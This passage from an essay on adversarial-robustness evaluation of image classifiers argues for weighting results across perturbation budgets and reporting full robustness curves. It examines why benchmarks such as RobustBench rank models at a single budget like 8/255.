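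Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is less systematic. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks with perturbations of at most 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image. When an attack succeeded, the altered image "not infrequently" looked to people like the wrong class too.

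Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score to 79.5 per cent. This is a reasonable way to estimate how close that model is to human performance, but a poor way to compare models. Their own model failed on every image they would drop, so dropping them can only raise its score. A rival that withstood attacks on many of those images would lose credit for them. The attacks also altered the images specifically to fool this model, and an attack on another model might leave the same images recognisable.

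### Weights over budgets

An upper limit still leaves open how much each budget below it should count. An evaluator who is unsure of the attacker's budget can express the uncertainty as weights. Let w(ε) be the weight on budget ε, never negative and adding up to 1 over all budgets. The expected robust accuracy is the weighted average height of the curve:

S = ∫ w(ε) ρ(ε) dε

If the attacker's budget is a random quantity B with distribution w, S is the probability that a randomly chosen image withstands the attack. An image withstands it when B is smaller than the image's minimal adversarial distance, so

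S = (1/N) Σ P(B < d(x))

Each image therefore earns the probability that the attacker's budget falls short of its distance.

Both familiar measures are special cases of weighting perturbation sizes. Accuracy at a budget of 8/255 puts all the weight on that size, so an image scores 1 if its distance exceeds 8/255 and 0 otherwise. An area score spreads the weight evenly up to a limit E, so an image scores its distance divided by E, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25, the invented models A and B score 28 and 36 per cent, which are their mean distances of 7 and 9 divided by 25.

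*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) similarly defines an area score by integrating a measure of robustness over perturbation budgets. It also defines a version limited to perturbations that keep the true label. This version would solve the problem of meaningful changes if someone could supply the true label of every altered image.

Weighting perturbation sizes makes sense even though an attacker who can make changes of 12/255 has no reason to stop at 8/255. The weights describe the evaluator's uncertainty about the largest change the attacker can make, or the variety of attackers that a system will face. If the evaluator knows the limit, all the weight belongs there and the fixed budget is correct.

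### When the weights do not matter

For two models A and B, the difference in expected robust accuracy is

S_A − S_B = ∫ w(ε) [ρ_A(ε) − ρ_B(ε)] dε

If A's curve is nowhere below B's, the bracket is never negative, so A scores at least as high as B under every weighting. Conversely, if A's curve is below B's at even one budget, B scores higher when all the weight is on that budget. Economists call the first case first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare gambles without knowing exactly how much someone values each prize.

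When both models are tested on the same number of images, we can check dominance by sorting each model's distances from smallest to largest and comparing them place by place. Model A dominates if its distance is at least as large as B's in every place. In the ten-image example, A's first six distances (0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9) match or exceed B's (0, 0, 0, 3, 5, 7), but in seventh place A has 9 and B has 14. Neither model dominates, so their ranking depends on the weights.

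The table compares two weightings of the same four budgets, in units of 1/255. The first reflects a belief that the attacker can probably make only small changes, and the second gives larger changes more weight.

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B | Cautious attacker | Bolder attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
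| 16 | 0% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| **Expected accuracy of A** | | | **52%** | **31%** |
| **Expected accuracy of B** | | | **47%** | **40%** |

Model A wins by 5 points under the first weighting and loses by 9 under the second. Neither weighting is absurd, and both cover the same range of budgets.

An upper limit on the budget can be enough to rank two models without any weights. Model A's curve is above model B's at every budget below 9. If people stop recognising the images at 9, only smaller budgets should count, and A ranks higher however the evaluator weights them. The same reasoning applies to the crossing between PGD-AT and TRADES that lies somewhere between 13/255 and 38/255. Much of that range is beyond the point where attacks start to change what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, so that crossing is a weak reason to prefer PGD-AT.

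### Justifying a limit and a set of weights

The most direct way to set an upper limit is to show people attacked images at a series of budgets and record how often they still choose the original label. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes an interface for doing this with MNIST and CIFAR-10. It shows one enlarged image at a time, with no time limit, and has a button for each of the ten classes and another marked "Cannot tell". Without that last button, people who couldn't recognise an image would have to guess, and they would be right about 10 per cent of the time, which could be mistaken for recognition at large budgets.

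The images for such a study should come from attacks on the robust models under comparison. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that people are more easily fooled by images made to attack robust networks than by those made to attack ordinary ones. A limit based on attacks against an ordinary network would therefore be too large. The evaluator also has to decide how much loss of recognition to tolerate, and to test the same people on the unaltered images so that ordinary mistakes do not count as effects of the attack.

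A single limit will still be too high for some images and too low for others. Addepalli and colleagues find that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given budget can change its label. With enough human labels, an evaluator could cap the perturbation size for each image at the point where people stop recognising it. Robustness beyond that point would then not count towards a model's score. This is more accurate than a common limit, but the cap depends on the attack used to find it, so the evaluator needs to use the same caps for every model in the comparison.

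The weights below the limit should follow from the purpose of the test:

- For a system with a known attacker, they should reflect what that attacker can do. If people check the images, an attacker has to avoid being noticed, and the chance of being noticed can be measured. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asks people whether photographs of birds have been perturbed. Each participant sees ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four with changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. An evaluator could give less weight to the sizes that people detect most often.
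- For measuring progress towards human vision, there is no attacker to model. Even weights up to the limit of human recognition are a reasonable default, because a person's answer stays the same over that whole range.

Weights give a developer more freedom than a single budget does. If the developer chooses them after seeing the curves, they can usually favour perturbation sizes on one side of the point where two curves cross. As with a fixed budget, the remedy is to publish the choice before the test. A weighted score is then as falsifiable as robust accuracy at 8/255, since a stronger attack can lower it.

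Evaluators who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on the winner. Suppose they know that the attacker's budget is either 8 or 12, with probability q that it is 12. Model A leads by 10 points at 8 and trails by 40 at 12, so the two models tie when

10(1 − q) = 40q

which gives q = 0.2. Anyone who thinks the attacker has more than a one-in-five chance of reaching 12 should choose model B, and the evaluators need only decide which side of that figure they are on.

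## Why do most benchmarks still rank models at one budget?

RobustBench, the best-known benchmark, ranks models at a single budget, although researchers have built several others around whole curves or distances. It began when many published defences barely worked, and one strong test at an agreed budget was enough to expose them. The best reason to keep that budget now is the long record of scores measured at it, but a leaderboard can add other budgets without losing that record.

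### From distances to a fixed budget

Robustness curves are older than evaluation at a fixed budget. Battista Biggio and colleagues used security evaluation curves from 2013 onward. DeepFool, in 2015, and Carlini and Wagner, in 2016, reported average distances to adversarial examples, which summarise a curve in one number.

The training method of Mądry and colleagues probably made it seem natural to measure accuracy at a single budget. Its inner step needs a budget, so every model trained this way has one, and the obvious test is whether the model withstands attacks at that budget. The shift was gradual, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* still names accuracy at a given budget and minimum distance as the two primary metrics, though it says both are often insufficient.

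### What papers reported

The advice to report curves is also old. Carlini and colleagues gave it in 2019, Risse and colleagues repeated it in 2020, and Liang and colleagues later made the same objection to comparisons at one budget. To see what researchers did in practice, Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020:

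- 12 gave results for only one budget.
- Five used at least two, but the number was arbitrary.
- Five considered a wide range of budgets.

The last group makes the practice look more common than it was. Three of its five papers were about randomised smoothing, which produces a certified radius for each image and therefore a curve without extra work. A fourth derived a theoretical error bound that depends on the budget. Only one, by Maini and colleagues, measured a full curve with attacks alone. Of the 18 papers that would have needed extra work to produce a curve, 17 did not provide a complete one.

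Even if the 22 papers were a random sample, the true share using one budget could be anywhere from about 34 to 75 per cent, because the sample is small. The count also doesn't measure RobustBench's effect on the habit, because RobustBench first appeared in October 2020, the same month as the survey.

Risse and colleagues believe that researchers kept using single budgets because they were unaware of the drawbacks. That may be true of some papers, but it explains RobustBench poorly. The leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, cites the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues and builds one of the guide's checks into its evaluation. Tools were also available, since Risse and colleagues released a Python module that computes curves for models in the main machine learning frameworks.

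### Where 8/255, 0.5 and 4/255 came from

RobustBench uses perturbation budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues say they use thresholds established in the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same, but they do not derive the numbers. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the customary thresholds. The origin of these budgets therefore has to be inferred from which models were available.

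By 2020, the customary ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The largest probably became the standard because two public models, Mądry and colleagues' network and TRADES, were trained for it. According to Croce and colleagues, testing new ℓ∞ attacks on these two models had become common practice. Anyone who wanted a figure comparable with earlier ones had to use the same budget.

The standard budget of 8/255 was applied a little loosely. An early version of the leaderboard's website, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, marks at least six of its 46 CIFAR-10 entries as using 0.031 instead, which is about 7.9/255. Near 8/255, the ResNet-18 that Sridhar and colleagues trained at that budget loses almost 5 points of accuracy for each additional 1/255, so the smaller budget could raise a score by nearly half a point. One of the six entries scored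 53.57 per cent, just above two models with 53.51 and 53.42. If its score was measured at 0.031, as the note implies, the rounding may have decided the order.

The usual budget on ImageNet fell sharply. Three of the eight ImageNet models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* were designed for 16/255, four times the budget that RobustBench adopted soon afterwards. The most likely reason is again which models were available. According to RobustBench, its budgets match those used to train the submitted models. Its ImageNet leaderboard had only six entries in 2021. There may be other reasons, such as very low accuracies at the larger budget.

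The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is the hardest to explain, and it is a mild test for today's models. The best ℓ2 model in a copy of RobustBench's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, classifies 95.5 per cent of unmodified images correctly and 85.0 per cent at 0.5. Across the 20 robustly trained models in the ℓ2 list, the rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.91, so ranking them at 0.5 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy. Among the top 20 models in the ℓ∞ list, the correlation is 0.53. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the ℓ∞ models are closer together in robust accuracy, but a larger ℓ2 budget would probably separate robustness from clean accuracy better.

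### What the benchmarks rank on

| Benchmark | What it compares | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Vision Challenge (2018) | models and attacks | median distance |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) | 16 models and 15 attacks | curves, with no overall score |
| RobustBench (2020) | models, with new entries welcome | accuracy at one budget |
| AttackBench (2024) | attacks | area under the curve |
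| Scionis and colleagues (2026) | 30 models | area under the curve |

Only one of these five uses a single budget. The single budget dominates because researchers widely use RobustBench and AutoAttack, and because its rivals had practical weaknesses unrelated to their metrics.

The 2018 challenge had a deadline, so it could identify only the best defences at that time. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy against budget and also against attack strength, measured in iterations or queries, to show how quickly an attack breaks each model. It does this for several kinds of attack, including some outside a defence's stated threat model. Its first finding was that the order of two defences can change with the budget or the number of iterations, so readers have many curves to interpret and no simple answer about which model is best.

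Croce and colleagues criticise that benchmark for covering few defences, leaving out some of the best defences and attacks, and sometimes reporting higher robustness than the original papers did. None of these objections is about its curves. RobustBench introduced stronger attacks and a growing list of models, and it could have reported curves as well, but it used a single budget.

ARES-Bench (2023), the successor to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, still evaluates models with robustness curves. Models from the same project now hold second, fifth, eighth and eleventh place in the ImageNet list that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, which ranks models at a budget of 4/255. Even researchers who evaluate with curves have reason to submit their models to a single-budget leaderboard.

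### A benchmark built to catch false claims

RobustBench was designed to address overstated claims of robustness. Its early list includes four published defences with robust accuracies below 2 per cent at a budget of 8/255. Another defence had reported 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack cut that to 18.5 per cent, and Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4 per cent by running the Square attack from 30 random starts instead of one.

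A single budget is enough to show differences this large. If a model was supposed to withstand changes of 8/255 but fails on nearly every image at that size, it has failed regardless of its accuracy at other budgets. In 2020, readers learned far more from a stronger attack at one budget than from weak attacks at ten.

The benchmark therefore concentrates on making that one measurement reliable. It excludes three kinds of models that standard attacks handle badly: those with mostly zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation procedure each time they classify an image. It also raises a warning when the gradient-free Square attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. If another evaluation gives a lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard reports that too.

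In May 2026, the package page that Croce and colleagues maintain listed 75 robustly trained CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞, with robust accuracies from 41.4 to 73.7 per cent. The models ranked 37th to 56th are within two percentage points of one another. In such a list, small differences between working defences matter more than they once did, and exposing broken defences matters much less.

The list also seems to be growing slowly. Its top model is still the one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, and it cites no papers published after that year. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded no changes to the project's code since March. The full leaderboard contains a few more models, according to the page, so newer entries may be missing from the list. Progress at 8/255 may have slowed, since Bartoldson and colleagues needed a great deal of computation for their result, or researchers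 may have stopped submitting models.

### One sortable number

A leaderboard has to rank its entries, and robust accuracy at one budget provides a single, easily understood number to rank them by.

A benchmark can rank models by a single number without using a single budget, as the median rule of the 2018 challenge and the 2026 defence score do. On RobustBench's leaderboards for common image corruptions, such as fog and noise, Croce and colleagues average accuracy over several kinds of corruption and several levels of severity. They also publish the separate results for CIFAR-10 in a file. The same arrangement would work for adversarial attacks, with an average over budgets as the headline figure. The ranking would still depend on the choice of budgets, as it does now.

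RobustBench already publishes two points on each curve by listing clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. Among the top ten CIFAR-10 models in the list from Croce and colleagues, 16 of the 45 pairs swap order between clean images and a budget of 8/255. If AutoAttack's figures are right, the two curves in each of these pairs cross below 8/255.

Most of the substantial reversals come from two entries that each combine two networks. Both have clean accuracies of about 95.2 per cent, at least 1.5 points above every other model in the top ten, but they rank sixth and eighth at 8/255. Someone expecting attacks of at most 1/255 might do better with one of them than with the top model. That depends on whether the robustness curves cross at, say, 0.5/255 or 5/255, which can't be determined from clean accuracy and accuracy at 8/255 alone.

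### Comparability with past results

A fixed budget lets researchers track progress over many years. At 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.0 per cent in RobustBench's early list, the best model in that list has 65.9 per cent, and the best in 2026 has 73.7 per cent. Researchers could not make this comparison if the reference budget changed with every new idea about perception or threat models.

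This is a good argument against replacing 8/255, but not against also reporting 4/255 and 12/255, since the old column would stay. Researchers would also need to retest older models at the new budgets, which is easier than it used to be. In 2021, 39 of the 63 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard were available for download. Croce and colleagues generally require entrants to share their trained networks with the maintainers, even unpublished ones, so the maintainers could test many of the remaining models too.

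The study by Scionis and colleagues shows that retesting is practical, since some of the models whose curves they measured date from 2019.

Fixed budgets have not always kept results comparable. The three ImageNet models designed for 16/255 do not appear in the ImageNet list at 4/255, so the older results on that dataset already cannot be compared with the newer ones.

### Training for the same budget

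Testing a model at the budget it was trained for seems fair. Croce and colleagues present this practice as one of RobustBench's strengths. They also repeat Carlini's criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested models under conditions they were not trained for and used excessively large perturbations.

The results of Scionis and colleagues give some support to testing at one budget when the models share a training norm. Eleven of their CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks and keep some accuracy at 8/255. If accuracy at that budget perfectly predicted the whole curve, the ratio of mean distance to accuracy at 8/255 would be the same for all eleven. The ratio varies by only about 8 per cent across ten of them. C1, whose training method was designed for larger perturbations, has the highest ratio.

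The fairness argument is partly circular, though, because developers and leaderboards each use 8/255 in part because the other does. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is, but the incentive is clear, since robustness beyond 8/255 doesn't raise a model's score on a leaderboard that tests at that budget.

MMA training, which does not aim at one fixed budget, ranks last among the 75 robustly trained ℓ∞ models listed by Croce and colleagues, with 41.4 per cent, and last among the 20 ℓ2 models. Croce and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that some entries have goals beyond accuracy at the fixed threshold.

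MMA's low rank does not prove that the benchmark is unfair to it, since its network is smaller than most of the others and the method dates from 2018. It might rank last at every other budget too. But a reader cannot check this from the leaderboard, and a method designed for a range of budgets should be tested over that range.

### The reliability of AutoAttack

AutoAttack has been tested more thoroughly at the reference budgets than at others. By 2021, researchers had also run many other attacks on the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, and the best three gave accuracies within 0.07 points of each other at 8/255. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have become too closely adapted to that model. Still, such close agreement suggests that the model's measured accuracy at this budget is nearly correct.

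This is a reason to trust AutoAttack's result at 8/255, but users can run AutoAttack at any budget by entering a different number. It also nearly matched the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues over whole ℓ∞ curves, which gives no sign that it stops working at other budgets.

Croce and colleagues also say they will replace AutoAttack in RobustBench if a new standardised, parameter-free attack consistently does better on a wide set of models with a similar amount of computation. Scionis and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this condition, using their smallest ensembles and the 13 models held out from the design of those ensembles.

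In ℓ2, the smallest ensemble is at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the reference budgets. It uses 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack averages about 4,300 on the same models. On this evidence, computing a whole ℓ2 curve takes slightly fewer queries than computing AutoAttack's single point. The maintainers could still reasonably wait, because one research group ran the comparison and its ensembles contain no gradient-free attack. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly ahead at the reference budgets, so under the rule there is no reason to replace it there.

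### Cost

Testing at extra budgets takes fewer queries than it appears to. AutoAttack uses roughly 10,000 queries on an image that withstands it and only a few hundred on one it breaks quickly. Suppose model A's accuracy is 80, 50 and 0 per cent at budgets of 4, 8 and 12. Three separate evaluations would take a total of about 13,000 queries per image on average, compared with 5,000 for the test at 8 alone.

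The tester can save much of this by starting with the largest budget. An image that withstands the attack at 12 also counts as robust at 8 and 4, so the tester doesn't need to attack it again. Images that fail at 12 go on to the test at 8, and those that fail there go on to 4. The attack then uses its full 10,000 queries only once for each robust image. The total for model A is about 8,000 queries per image, 60 per cent more than for a single budget.

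A real attack can fail at a budget of 12 and still succeed at 8, so the shortcut can make a model look more robust than it is at the smaller budgets. The tester can estimate this error by repeating the smaller-budget tests on a sample of images.

When computation is limited, testing more budgets means testing fewer images. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per model, whereas RobustBench gives scores to a hundredth of a point, which corresponds to the full test set of 10,000. In the smaller test, the accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 51.1 per cent for C1 and 51.0 per cent for C18. What appear to be the same two networks score 51.1 and 49.3 per cent in the list from Croce and colleagues. The gap of 1.8 points shrank to 0.1 on the smaller set, so someone who cares only about accuracy at 8/255 would do better to use the computation for more images than for more budgets.

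### Defaults in the software

The software's examples also favour a single budget, although nobody has measured how much this affects what researchers report. When Croce and colleagues show how to use their function for testing a new model, they specify the dataset and the norm but not a budget. AutoAttack takes one budget per run, while Foolbox's attacks accept a list of budgets. The example on RobustBench's package page uses Foolbox, but Croce and colleagues put only one value in the list, 8/255. A researcher who copies the example gets one point on the curve, but could get several by adding more budgets to the list.
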